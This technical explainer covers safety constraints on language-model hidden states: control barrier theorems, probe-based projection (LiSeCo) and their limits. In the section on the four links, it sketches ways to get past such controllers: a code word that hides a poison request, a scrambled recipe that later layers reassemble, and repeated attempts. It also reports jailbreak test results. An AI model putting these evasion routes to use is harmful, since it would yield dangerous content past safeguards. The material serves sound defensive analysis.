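# Guarantees for safety constraints on language models' hidden states: control barrier theorems and what tests show

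## What is a safety constraint on a language model's hidden states?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To produce each word, it computes long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which carry information about the subject of the text and what is likely to come next. A safety constraint on hidden states requires them to stay within a region defined as safe. While the model is writing, a controller changes any state that would otherwise leave that region. Researchers hope that text produced from states within the region will not contain harmful content, such as instructions for making a poison.

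Since 2024, several research groups have given mathematical guarantees for rules of this kind. Some use control barrier functions, which control engineers use to prove that a machine such as a robot never leaves a set of safe states. For a language model, such a proof covers hidden states, which are vectors, but users and regulators care about text, so it matters how the model turns those vectors into text.

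### From prompt to text

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, each layer has two main parts. An attention block brings in information from the vectors at the same position and at earlier ones, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that was already there. In the notation of Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, layer $\ell$ computes

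$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MHA}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{FFN}},$$

where the two added terms come from the attention block and the feed-forward block. The vector $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and there is one for every layer at every token position. The numbers get large quickly. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 hidden states, or about 13 million numbers, before the first word of the answer.

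After the last layer, $L$, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix $W_U$ that yields one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L)).$$

Here $x_{\le t}$ is the text so far, $x_{t+1}$ is the next token, and LN is a rescaling step. The formula uses only the state at the last position. Positions can't attend to later ones, so only the last has access to the whole text. A sampler draws one token at random according to the probabilities, the program appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the new last position. A long answer takes hundreds of these rounds.

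The sampler draws tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to different tokens, and then to different hidden states. Attention at every layer also uses the states at earlier positions, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the running sum of updates as the only channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. A change to one hidden state therefore affects the later layers at the same position and the tokens that come after.

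The literature uses the "trajectory" of a hidden state to mean two different things. *LiSeCo* (Cheng and Amo Alonso, 2024) follows the state from layer to layer while the model computes a single token. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) follows the state at one fixed layer from token to token. A proof that the state stays safe along one of these paths does not show that it stays safe along the other.

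### Probes, boundaries and steering

No one can look at 4,096 numbers and see that a reply is about to turn dangerous. A small classifier often can pick this up, however, and researchers call such a classifier a probe. They run the language model over texts that people or other classifiers have labelled as safe or unsafe, save the hidden states at a chosen layer, and train the probe to reproduce the labels. The simplest kind is linear:

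$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid h) = \sigma(W^\top h + c).$$

The vector $W$ holds one weight for each number in the hidden state, $c$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, uses probes of this form to screen conversations while the model writes. When a probe flags a conversation, a second check that takes more compute examines it. The probes do not change the hidden state.

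The labels are crude because they normally apply to a whole reply, while the probe has to score single tokens. Tran and colleagues label every hidden state in an unsafe reply "unsafe", including the states behind its harmless opening words. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's scores over a window of neighbouring tokens during training, because otherwise one token with an unusually high score could cause the whole reply to be classified as unsafe.

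Probes work well but not perfectly. On the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of harmful and harmless text. (F1 combines the share of harmful texts that the probe flags with the share of flagged texts that are harmful.) *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a cut-off chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but harmful-sounding prompts in one set.

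To see how a probe becomes a constraint, take a hidden state with two numbers instead of 4,096, and a probe that computes the score $2h_1 - h_2 - 1$, where a positive score means unsafe. The state $(1, 2)$ scores $-1$ and is safe. The state $(2, 1)$ scores $2$ and is unsafe. The line on which the score is exactly zero is the probe's decision boundary; with 4,096 numbers it is a flat surface, and with a more flexible classifier it can be curved. Now flip the sign and define

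$$b(h) = 1 - 2h_1 + h_2.$$

The function $b(h)$ is zero or greater on the safe side of the line and negative on the other. The states with $b(h) \ge 0$ form the safe set, and the constraint is that the state must stay in this set at every step. The classifier is the same one that sorted states after the fact, but a controller now uses it to determine which states to avoid.

The controller acts by steering, which means changing hidden states while the model generates text, without changing its weights. The basic technique, which *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) traces to work by Turner and colleagues in 2023, adds a fixed vector to the hidden state. A common way to compute that vector is to average the states from one set of examples and subtract the average from a contrasting set. In the two-number example, adding $(-1, 1)$ to the unsafe state $(2, 1)$ gives $(1, 2)$, which is safe. But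 adding the same vector to $(1, 2)$, which is already safe, moves it to $(0, 3)$, and unnecessary changes can make the text worse. Later methods therefore intervene only when some condition holds. For methods with a constraint, the natural condition is that the state is on the wrong side of the boundary or heading there.

Cheng and Amo Alonso would reserve "steering" for nudges that come without a guarantee, and "control" for methods that provably put the state inside a specified region. Most authors are less strict, and Tran and colleagues call their method steering although they prove a theorem about it. The distinction is useful because a method can push states in the right direction on average and still leave a particular state outside the region.

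### Why people want a guarantee

Developers already train language models to refuse dangerous requests. Training makes harmful answers rare on prompts that resemble the training examples. It does not prove anything about the remaining prompts, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has written to find the failures that training left behind. (Some authors use the term for any technique that gets past a model's safeguards, including the filters around the model.)

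Testers have found many of these failures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 covers two years of work on more than 30 systems, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system whose safeguards it tested. It also saw progress. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. But that progress came from work on safeguards. The institute found almost no correlation between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, so there is little reason to expect the problem to go away as models become more capable.

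Testing cannot show that no failures are left. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026), a comparison by a non-profit research group, describes several hundred thousand attack prompts against four leading models. The testers looked for "universal" jailbreaks, meaning reusable ones that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons. They broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI adds that the good result for the last two models is "not a certificate of safety", since it covers only the attacks that the group ran.

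An attacker who can keep trying may also get past a safeguard that rarely fails. In November 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, gave a 1.4% chance that a single attempt would break GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical-weapons safeguards, and a 5.7% chance for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which is a crude assumption, 50 attempts at 1.4% would succeed at least once about half the time.

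A theorem of the form "for every state that meets these conditions, the next state is safe" gives a different kind of guarantee. It covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided the conditions hold, which is attractive to anyone who has seen defences fail against new prompts.

### The four links from theorem to safe text

A theorem about hidden states guarantees something about text only if four separate conditions hold. For example, the owners of a chatbot with 32 layers might want it never to explain how to make a certain poison. They train a probe at layer 20, turn it into a barrier function $b$, and install a controller that steers the state at layer 20 for each token the chatbot writes.

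**The first link is that the theorem keeps the modelled state in the safe set.** The theorem applies to a mathematical model of how the state moves, under certain conditions, such as that the controller can always make a large enough correction. Suppose the chatbot's owners cap the size of each correction because large ones garble the text. The state has $b = 0.5$. A hostile prompt would lower $b$ by 3 at the next step, and the capped controller can raise it by at most 1. Even with the largest correction allowed, $b$ falls to $-1.5$, which is outside the safe set. The theorem is still correct, because its condition on the controller was not met.

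**Link 2 is that the real language model behaves like the modelled one.** Barrier theorems come from engineering, where a state typically moves smoothly through time, but a language model moves in jumps from token to token. Tran and colleagues address this by treating the difference between two successive hidden states as a local approximation to smooth motion. Suppose the chatbot's controller predicts a small step because the last few steps were small. The sampler then draws "Certainly" where "Sorry" was slightly more likely, and the next hidden state lands far across the boundary, although the modelled state never crossed it.

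**Link 3: the boundary separates safe from unsafe.** The mathematics holds for any suitable function $b$, even one that doesn't separate safe states from unsafe ones. If $b(h) = 1$ for every $h$, every state is in the safe set, so no state ever leaves it and the chatbot is as dangerous as before. More plausible errors come from the training data. Suppose that every unsafe example used to train the probe mentioned the poison by name. An attacker explains early in the conversation that "grandmother's special soup" is code for the poison, then asks how to make the soup. The hidden state falls among those for cooking questions, well inside the safe set, and the chatbot gives the recipe. The controller can also make the opposite error and push the chatbot to refuse a nurse's question about an antidote.

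**Link 4: a safe state at one layer and position leads to safe text.** The constraint applies only at layer 20 and only to tokens the chatbot writes. Twelve more layers follow, and their attention blocks can still retrieve information from the prompt, where the controller never intervened. Suppose an attacker pastes in a scrambled version of the recipe and asks the chatbot to put the words in order. At layer 20, the state represents a harmless sorting task, and the probe correctly classifies it as harmless. The later layers then retrieve the words from the prompt one at a time, and the chatbot writes out the recipe.

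Cheng and Amo Alonso hypothesize that controlling a model's hidden states also controls its text. They test this experimentally and note that a guarantee for the text would require rigid assumptions. Tran and colleagues' guarantee likewise depends on the barrier capturing the intended property, and they do not claim a worst-case guarantee for the generated text.

A broken link does not mean that the chatbot produces harmful text. A state can cross a badly placed boundary while the model writes a perfectly good refusal. It means that the theorem no longer gives a reason to expect safe text. One can put this in numbers. If link $i$ fails in a share $\varepsilon_i$ of conversations, an unsafe reply requires at least one failure, so

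$$P(\text{unsafe reply}) \le \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_4.$$

If a proof's conditions hold, $\varepsilon_1$ is zero, but the other three terms are unchanged. Those terms also depend on who writes the prompts. For example, the scrambled recipe might appear once in ten million ordinary conversations, but an attacker who knows it works will use it every time.

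## What does a control barrier theorem guarantee, and under what conditions?

For a car or a walking robot, engineers can write down equations for how the machine moves. In the theory of control barrier functions, these take the form of a control-affine system:

$$\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u.$$

Here $x$ is the state of the machine (for a car, its position and speed), not a token as in the formulas above, and $\dot x$ is the rate at which the state changes. The drift $f(x)$ is the rate at which the state would change with no input. The input $u$ is what the controller chooses, such as the force from the engine or brakes, and $g(x)$ determines how $u$ affects the rate of change.

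As with the probe, a function $b$ defines the safe set as the states where $b(x) \ge 0$. For a car with adaptive cruise control, *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines $b$ as the distance to the car ahead minus the car's own speed times a minimum time gap. With a gap of two seconds and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car is in the safe set when the car ahead is at least 40 metres away. The goal is forward invariance, which means that if the car starts in the safe set, it never leaves.

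### The condition and its proof

As the state moves, $b$ changes at the rate

$$\dot b = \nabla b(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big),$$

where the gradient $\nabla b$ is a vector that points in the direction in which $b$ rises fastest. In the 1940s Nagumo proved that a system without inputs stays in the set exactly when $\dot b \ge 0$ at every point of the boundary, provided the gradient is not zero there. That is a fine test for a system that already exists, but a poor recipe for a controller, which could do nothing until the last instant and would then have to act abruptly. Demanding $\dot b \ge 0$ everywhere is too strict, because then the car could never close a gap, however large.

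Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, which refined a definition from their earlier conference papers, chose a condition between the two:

$$\nabla b\cdot(f + gu) \ge -\alpha b, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Deep inside the safe set $b$ is large, so it may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. The function $b$ is a control barrier function if at every state at least one allowed input satisfies this inequality. (The general definition replaces $\alpha b$ by $\alpha(b)$, where $\alpha$ is any continuous, strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$.)

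Now suppose the controller always picks an input that satisfies the inequality. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\Big(e^{\alpha t}\, b\Big) = e^{\alpha t}\big(\dot b + \alpha b\big) \ge 0,$$

so $e^{\alpha t}b$ never decreases, and therefore

$$b(x(t)) \ge b(x(0))\,e^{-\alpha t}.$$

The theorem guarantees only that if $b$ is zero or greater at the start, it stays zero or greater. This follows from a simple case of the comparison lemma, a standard result that bounds a changing quantity by the solution of a simpler equation. For the general $\alpha(b)$, the 2016 paper uses Nagumo's theorem instead.

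The paper also proves a converse for closed and bounded sets. If such a set is forward invariant, then $b$ satisfies the inequality on it for some function $\alpha$, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. The converse can fail for unbounded sets. The paper gives a system in the plane whose state never leaves the region above a parabola, although no choice of $\alpha$ satisfies the inequality there. The safe side of a linear probe is also unbounded, so failing to find a suitable $\alpha$ would not prove that states leave it.

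### The filter that changes as little as possible

The theorem leaves the controller a choice, since many inputs may satisfy the inequality. Usually there is already an intended input $u_d$, from a driver or from another controller that pursues the actual goal. A safety filter applies the allowed input closest to it:

$$\min_u \|u - u_d\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla b\cdot(f + gu) \ge -\alpha b.$$

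This is a quadratic program, which means that it minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints. Computers solve such problems fast enough to run one many times a second. With a single constraint there is not even a need for a solver. Write $p = (\nabla b\cdot g)^\top$ for the effect of the input on $b$, and let

$$a = \nabla b\cdot(f + g u_d) + \alpha b$$

be the amount by which the intended input passes or fails the test. If $a \ge 0$, the filter leaves $u_d$ alone. If $a < 0$, the closest allowed input lies on the edge of the allowed region, straight along $p$ from $u_d$. Substituting $u = u_d + \lambda p$ into the constraint gives $a + \lambda\|p\|^2 = 0$, hence

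$$u = u_d + \max\!\left(0,\; -\frac{a}{\|p\|^2}\right) p.$$

*Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (Gacsi, Cohen and Molnar, 2025) gives the same formula with a weight for each component of the input.

An example with one number shows the filter at work. Let the system be $\dot x = u$, so that the input is simply the speed, and let $b(x) = 1 - x^2$, so that the safe set runs from $-1$ to $1$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and an intended input of 1, which on its own would carry the state out of the set. The gradient is $-2x$, and the condition becomes $-2xu \ge -(1 - x^2)$. For positive $x$ this means

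$$u \le \frac{1 - x^2}{2x}.$$

| State $x$ | $b(x)$ | Largest allowed input | Input applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Up to about $x = 0.41$ the filter does nothing. Beyond that, it slows the state more and more, so the state approaches 1 without crossing it. With a larger $\alpha$, the filter starts acting closer to 1 and then slows the state more sharply. At $x = 0.9$, for example, the speed limit is 0.53 with $\alpha = 5$ instead of 0.106.

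The theorem guarantees only that the state stays in the safe set, not that it gets where the intended input was taking it. For example, a robot that drives straight at a round pillar, with its goal directly behind, can stop in front of the pillar and stay there. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) cites several analyses in which filters of this type create such unwanted resting points, some of which attract nearby states.

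### What breaks when a condition fails

The proof is short because the theorem's conditions already include most of what it needs. Small changes to the one-dimensional example can break these conditions one at a time.

The filter computes its answer from $f$ and $g$, so both have to be right. Suppose the engineer models the system as $\dot x = u$, but a steady current makes it $\dot x = u + 0.1$. At $x = 1$ the filter permits an input of 0, and the current carries the state out of the safe set. Once outside, $b$ is negative and the inequality requires an inward push, so the state comes to rest at about $x = 1.105$. Ames and colleagues stress this pull towards the set in their 2019 overview, because noise and modelling errors push real machines across the boundary. The pull limits how far the state drifts, but the state stays outside the safe set while the current lasts.

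Starting outside the set has a similar effect. From $x = 2$, where $b = -3$, the proof gives only $b \ge -3e^{-t}$. The state moves back towards the boundary and is at $x = 1.07$ or closer after three units of time, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it ever enters the set.

The condition also contains the gradient of $b$, so $b$ must have one. A classifier that outputs $+1$ for every state between $-1$ and $1$ and $-1$ for every other state has no gradient where its output jumps, and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Inside the set the inequality becomes $0 \ge -1$, so every input satisfies it, including those that move the state out of the set. A smooth function can also fail if its gradient is zero at the boundary. For example, with $b(x) = (1 - x)^3$ the safe set is $x \le 1$. A state that moves right at constant speed 1 satisfies the general inequality throughout that set, for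 $\alpha(b) = 3b^{2/3}$, but still crosses the boundary. The 2019 overview therefore adds the requirement that the gradient is not zero on the boundary, which the 2016 paper had not stated.

The controller must also be smooth enough, which usually means locally Lipschitz. Near any state, the change in its output is then at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state. Together with the same assumption about $f$ and $g$, this ensures that the equation has exactly one solution from each starting point. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which the quadratic program produces such a controller.

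Control authority is the ability of the input to change $b$ at the present state. Where $\nabla b\cdot g = 0$, the input cannot do this, so the drift alone has to satisfy the inequality. Gacsi and colleagues use a strict version of this condition to test whether $b$ is a control barrier function when inputs are unlimited. In the original example the gradient vanishes at $x = 0$, but $b = 1$ there and nothing needs correcting. If the system is changed to $\dot x = 1 + (1 - x)u$, the drift pushes right and the input's effect weakens as the state nears 1. The filter then needs an input of about $-9$ at $x = 0.9$ and about $-99$ at $x = 0.99$, and no input works at $x = 1$.

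Limits on real inputs can make it impossible to keep a system inside a chosen set, even when the input still affects the state. Let $\dot x = x + u$, so that the drift pushes away from zero, and let $u$ lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. At $x = 1$ the drift is 1, and the strongest correction still leaves a net outward speed of 0.5. No controller can therefore keep every trajectory that starts between $-1$ and $1$ inside that interval. The largest interval for which a controller can do this runs from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, and the engineer has to find it and use it as the safe set. The definition in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023) makes the input limits explicit by allowing only inputs from the permitted range.

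Finally, the proof assumes that the controller updates its input continuously. If the state started at $x = 0.5$ and the controller held the permitted input of 0.75 for one unit of time, the state would end at 1.25. This assumption is a serious worry for language models because their hidden states change in steps.

### Limited inputs: a test on a fighter jet

Finding the smaller interval was easy in one dimension, but doing the equivalent for systems with many state variables is one of the hardest parts of the subject. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* that the exact answer requires solving a partial differential equation, and that the computation needed grows so steeply with the number of variables that this is impractical for high-dimensional systems.

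The engineers get around this problem with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. They first find a small set of states in which the backup controller is known to keep the aircraft safe. During flight, a computer simulates what would happen if the backup took over now. The present state counts as safe if the simulated path stays within every limit and ends in the small set within a fixed time. This gives a larger safe set without requiring a formula for its boundary. As the aircraft approaches that boundary, the filter blends the pilot's command with the backup command, in a mix that can range from all pilot to all backup.

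Singletary and colleagues tested this with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on a modified F-16, in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The constraints covered g-forces, altitude, the borders of a permitted area, and combinations of these. The pilot tried to violate them, and they held in every test. Fourteen scenarios are too few to establish a low failure rate, but they show that the theory can work on a real aircraft, even when the pilot works against it. The engineers had a good model of how the aircraft flies and a manoeuvre that they already trusted, and the simulation depends on both.

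### Relative degree

Sometimes the input does influence $b$, but with a delay. Consider a car at position $p$ with speed $v$, driving towards a wall at position 1. The driver controls the acceleration:

$$\dot p = v, \qquad \dot v = u.$$

The natural barrier function is $b = 1 - p$, the distance to the wall. Its rate of change is $-v$, which does not contain the input $u$, because braking changes the distance only by first changing the speed. The relative degree, which is the number of times $b$ must be differentiated before $u$ appears, is two here. The barrier inequality becomes $v \le \alpha(1 - p)$, a speed limit that braking cannot enforce immediately.

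The usual remedy is to treat the speed limit as a second barrier. Define

$$b_2 = \dot b + \alpha b = \alpha(1 - p) - v$$

and require $\dot b_2 \ge -\alpha_2 b_2$. With both constants equal to 1 this gives $u \le (1 - p) - 2v$, which the driver can obey. At $p = 0.5$ and $v = 0.3$ the car must brake at a rate of at least 0.1. If $b_2$ starts at zero or greater it stays there, which in turn keeps $b$ there. But the start now has to satisfy both conditions. A car at $p = 0.5$ with $v = 0.8$ has not hit anything, and the theorem nevertheless gives it no guarantee, because $b_2 = -0.3$.

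Ames and colleagues' 2019 overview extends the construction to any relative degree and applies it to a two-legged robot that must step on stepping stones. The construction can fail when the input affects the new barrier at some states but not others. In Gacsi and colleagues' simulation of an inverted pendulum, this standard construction required infeasible inputs from some starting points. They avoid this with a different barrier, which subtracts a penalty when the system is moving less safely than a reference controller prescribes.

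### Allowing for errors in the model and the measurements

Engineers know that their equations are never exact and their sensors never perfect, so they add a margin. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, strengthen the inequality to

$$\nabla b\cdot(f + gu) \ge -\alpha b + \gamma_1\|\nabla b\cdot g\| + \gamma_2\|\nabla b\cdot g\|^2.$$

The extra terms are large where the input has a strong effect on $b$, because an error in the input does the most damage there. Suppose the input actually applied differs from the chosen one by at most $\bar d$. If $\bar d \le \gamma_1$, the original set stays forward invariant. If the error is larger, the state may leave, but it stays in the inflated set where

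$$b(x) \ge -\frac{(\bar d - \gamma_1)^2}{4\gamma_2\alpha}.$$

The current of 0.1 in the earlier example has the same effect as an input error. With $\gamma_1 = 0.1$, the limit on $u$ drops by at least 0.1 for positive $x$, which cancels the current and keeps the state below 1. If the current is 0.3 and $\gamma_2 = 0.05$, the bound is $b \ge -0.2$, so the state cannot exceed about 1.095.

Errors in measuring the state can be treated the same way. A controller that reads the wrong state computes the wrong input, but if the controller is continuous, a small reading error causes only a small input error. Nanayakkara and colleagues tested this in simulation with a robot in a corridor, using false readings that made it seem further from the walls than it was. The ordinary filter let the robot violate the constraint with errors as small as 0.1. The strengthened filter prevented violations for errors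 up to some threshold, but with $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = 2$ and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor instead of following its route. Very large margins can reduce the tolerance for reading errors, because they make the controller react sharply to tiny differences.

In some cases, no margin helps. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2026) again uses $\dot x = x + u$ with $b = 1 - x^2$ and $\alpha = 1$, but with unlimited inputs. Suppose the sensor reads 0 but may be off by up to 0.8. If the true state is 0.8, the inequality requires an input of $-0.575$ or lower. If it is $-0.8$, the inequality requires $0.575$ or higher. No single input satisfies both, even though the sensor reading is at the centre of the safe set. In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, a filter that was safe at every step still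 led the system into a region where no safe input existed. The paper proposes additional barriers that keep the system out of such regions, and proves that they work for certain classes of system.

Measuring the state is less of a problem for a language model, because the computer running the model can read every hidden state directly. Finding an equation for how the state changes is harder, and researchers may be tempted to choose one that makes the theorem easy to prove.

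### When almost any function qualifies

The simplest equation is $\dot x = u$, where $x$ is now a vector. The controller sets the state's velocity directly, and there is no drift. Adding a chosen vector to a hidden state looks much like this if one ignores everything the model itself does.

For the system $\dot x = u$, every differentiable function $b$ meets the barrier condition on its own safe set, where $b(x) \ge 0$. Choosing $u = 0$ there keeps the state still, so $\dot b = 0$ and the barrier inequality becomes $0 \ge -\alpha b$, which is true. Outside the set, the controller has to move the state back. The input $u = c\,\nabla b$ raises $b$ at the rate $c\|\nabla b\|^2$, which can be made as large as needed if the gradient is not zero. Gacsi and colleagues use a slightly stricter form of this fact, that a smooth function is a control barrier function for $\dot x = u$ if its gradient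 is zero only where the function is positive.

The theorem therefore tells us very little about the system. Even a probe trained on random labels would satisfy the barrier condition. A moving car, by contrast, cannot stop instantly, so proving that a function is a barrier under the car's real braking limits shows that the brakes are strong enough to stop it in time. With $\dot x = u$, the controller's ability to counteract the system's own motion is assumed, because the equation gives the system no motion of its own.

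The filter formula and its measure of how large a correction is needed remain correct and may be useful. With no drift, the smallest correction has length $|a|/\|\nabla b\|$, so a flat barrier requires large changes. But a language model has drift, and a barrier theorem constrains the model only if the theorem's equation includes that drift or its controller can overcome it.

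## What is guaranteed when the constraint is a linear boundary?

The barrier theorems for cars and aircraft need an equation to predict how the machine moves. A language model doesn't need this prediction if the boundary of the safe set is flat. After a layer finishes, the computer can read the hidden state directly and move it to the safe side before the next layer starts.

### The shortest way across a flat boundary

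Write the probe's score as $s(h) = w \cdot h + c$, where a positive score means unsafe. If $s(h) > 0$, the controller needs the smallest vector $\theta$ for which $s(h + \theta) \le 0$. Since $s(h+\theta) = s(h) + w\cdot\theta$, this requires $w \cdot \theta \le -s(h)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot\theta$ is never below $-\|w\|\,\|\theta\|$, so every suitable $\theta$ has length at least $s(h)/\|w\|$. Only a vector pointing straight against $w$ can be that short:

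$$\theta = -\frac{s(h)}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

Mathematicians call this step projection onto a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

In the two-number example, the score was $2h_1 - h_2 - 1$, so $w = (2, -1)$ and $\|w\|^2 = 5$. The unsafe state $(2, 1)$ has a score of 2. The correction $-\tfrac{2}{5}(2, -1) = (-0.8, 0.4)$ moves it to $(1.2, 1.4)$, where the score is exactly zero. This correction has length 0.89, while the fixed steering vector $(-1, 1)$, which also made this state safe, has length 1.41.

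The projection's formula closely resembles the safety filter's, but the filter only limits how fast $b$ may fall. The projection sets $b$ directly, so it needs almost none of the barrier theorem's conditions. The corrected state is on the boundary, apart from rounding errors, even if the layer moved the state in one jump or left it far outside the safe set. The first link from theorem to safe text therefore holds by arithmetic. The second link, that the real model behaves like the modelled one, can't fail at this layer because the projection doesn't model how the state moves.

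The guarantee requires the projection to allow corrections of any size. If their length were capped at 0.5, the state $(2, 1)$ would end with a score of 0.88, which is still unsafe.

### LiSeCo: a boundary at every layer

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) applied this projection to language models in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*. Their method, LiSeCo (Linear Semantic Control), uses one trained linear probe per layer to estimate the probability of unwanted content. While the model runs, if a layer's probe gives a probability above a threshold $\tau$, LiSeCo adds to that layer's state the smallest vector that brings the probability down to $\tau$.

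The threshold simply shifts the boundary. The probe turns the score into a probability $\sigma(s)$, and $\sigma(s) \le \tau$ means the same as $s \le \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}$. The correction becomes

$$\theta = -\frac{s(h) - \ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

For the state $(2, 1)$, which the example probe rates 88% likely to be unsafe, stricter thresholds require longer corrections:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Highest allowed score | Corrected state | Length of correction |
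|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | (1.20, 1.40) | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | −2.20 | (0.32, 1.84) | 1.88 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | (−0.64, 2.32) | 2.95 |

A stricter threshold also affects more states. The state $(1, 2)$ has a probability of 27%, so the controller leaves it unchanged at $\tau = 0.5$ but moves it at $\tau = 0.1$.

Cheng and colleagues started with the harder problem of choosing the corrections at all layers together to minimize their total size. Solving it would have required sending gradients back through the network while it generates text, with no assurance of finding the best answer, so they treat each layer separately. The guarantee still holds because each correction starts from the state that the layer actually produced, which includes the effects of earlier corrections. But the total change may be larger than necessary, since a larger correction at one layer might have made several later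 ones unnecessary. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* addresses this problem by approximating each layer with a linear map, so that the controller can account for a correction's effect on later layers.

For the first experiments, on toxic language, Cheng and colleagues trained the probes on about 24,000 online comments that people had labelled. The probes correctly classified 86% to 90% of held-out comments, averaged over layers. Three models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B) then continued passages from the web, and a separate classifier measured the toxicity of the results. LiSeCo reduced toxicity on prompts that had led to toxic text without steering. With $\tau = 0.01$, it did about as well on Llama as instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions, but there were only 25 to 37 such prompts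 per model. The method made generation 8% to 17% slower.

The current version of the paper, Cheng and Amo Alonso's *LiSeCo*, adds the tasks of reducing negative sentiment and switching from English to Spanish. The controller now keeps the probe's output within a range, so it can raise a score as well as lower it. Cheng and Amo Alonso tried ranges across the whole scale, and the corrected states always scored within the chosen range. This shows that the program implements the formula correctly, but it is not evidence about the text, because the same probes determined the corrections and scored the states.

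### What the word "guaranteed" referred to

The abstract of the 2024 version called the intervention "guaranteed (in probability) to steer the output into the allowed region", which is more than a projection can guarantee. The probability is a number that the probe computes from a hidden state. With $\tau = 0.01$, the projection is certain to bring that number down to 0.01, even if the probe is wrong about every text. This does not guarantee that at most one reply in a hundred will be toxic.

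In the 2024 experiments, lower thresholds led to fewer toxic continuations, but on Llama and Pythia the share of toxic text did not stay below the threshold. Cheng and colleagues wrote that in theory it should have, and attributed the discrepancy to probes that had learned toxicity only approximately. The correlation between the probes' scores and the separate classifier's was 0.38 on Mistral, 0.20 on Llama and 0.06 on Pythia (not statistically significant).

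Cheng and colleagues narrowed the abstract for a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, promising only to steer hidden-state trajectories away from regions with undesired meanings. The retitled version drops "performative guarantees" from the title and limits the guarantee to hidden states.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also give a condition under which the guarantee would extend to text. Let $F(h)$ be the toxicity of the text that the remaining layers produce from the state $h$. If the probe's output equals $F(h)$ for every possible vector $h$, then keeping the probe's output in a range keeps the toxicity in that range too. They concede that this rarely holds, and it seems unlikely to hold for a real model, because the probe is a weighted sum put through a simple curve, while the remaining layers are highly nonlinear. The condition also assumes that the text depends on only one hidden state, although attention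 reads the states at earlier positions and a reply contains many tokens. The probe would also have to be accurate on states that the controller has just moved, and its training data contain none.

The Spanish task is the clearest test of the fourth link, from a safe state to safe text, because it is easy to tell whether a text is in Spanish. When Cheng and Amo Alonso steered every layer from the eighth onwards, a language classifier gave the output an average probability of being Spanish of 0.99 on Llama and Mistral, and about 0.91 on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. When they steered only the first layer or only the last, the average was between 0.40 and 0.47 on all three models. Steering only the middle layer gave 0.78 on Llama and less on the others. By the theorem, the constraint held at the steered layer in all these runs. Half of the prompts in the main test set led to Spanish text without any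 steering. If this comparison used the same mix, steering only the first or last layer had almost no effect.

Steering every layer has a cost. Compared with starting at the eighth layer, it doubled the perplexity of Llama's text, from 11.0 to 21.5, and raised Mistral's from 11.8 to 41.8. (Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and unnatural text usually scores high.)

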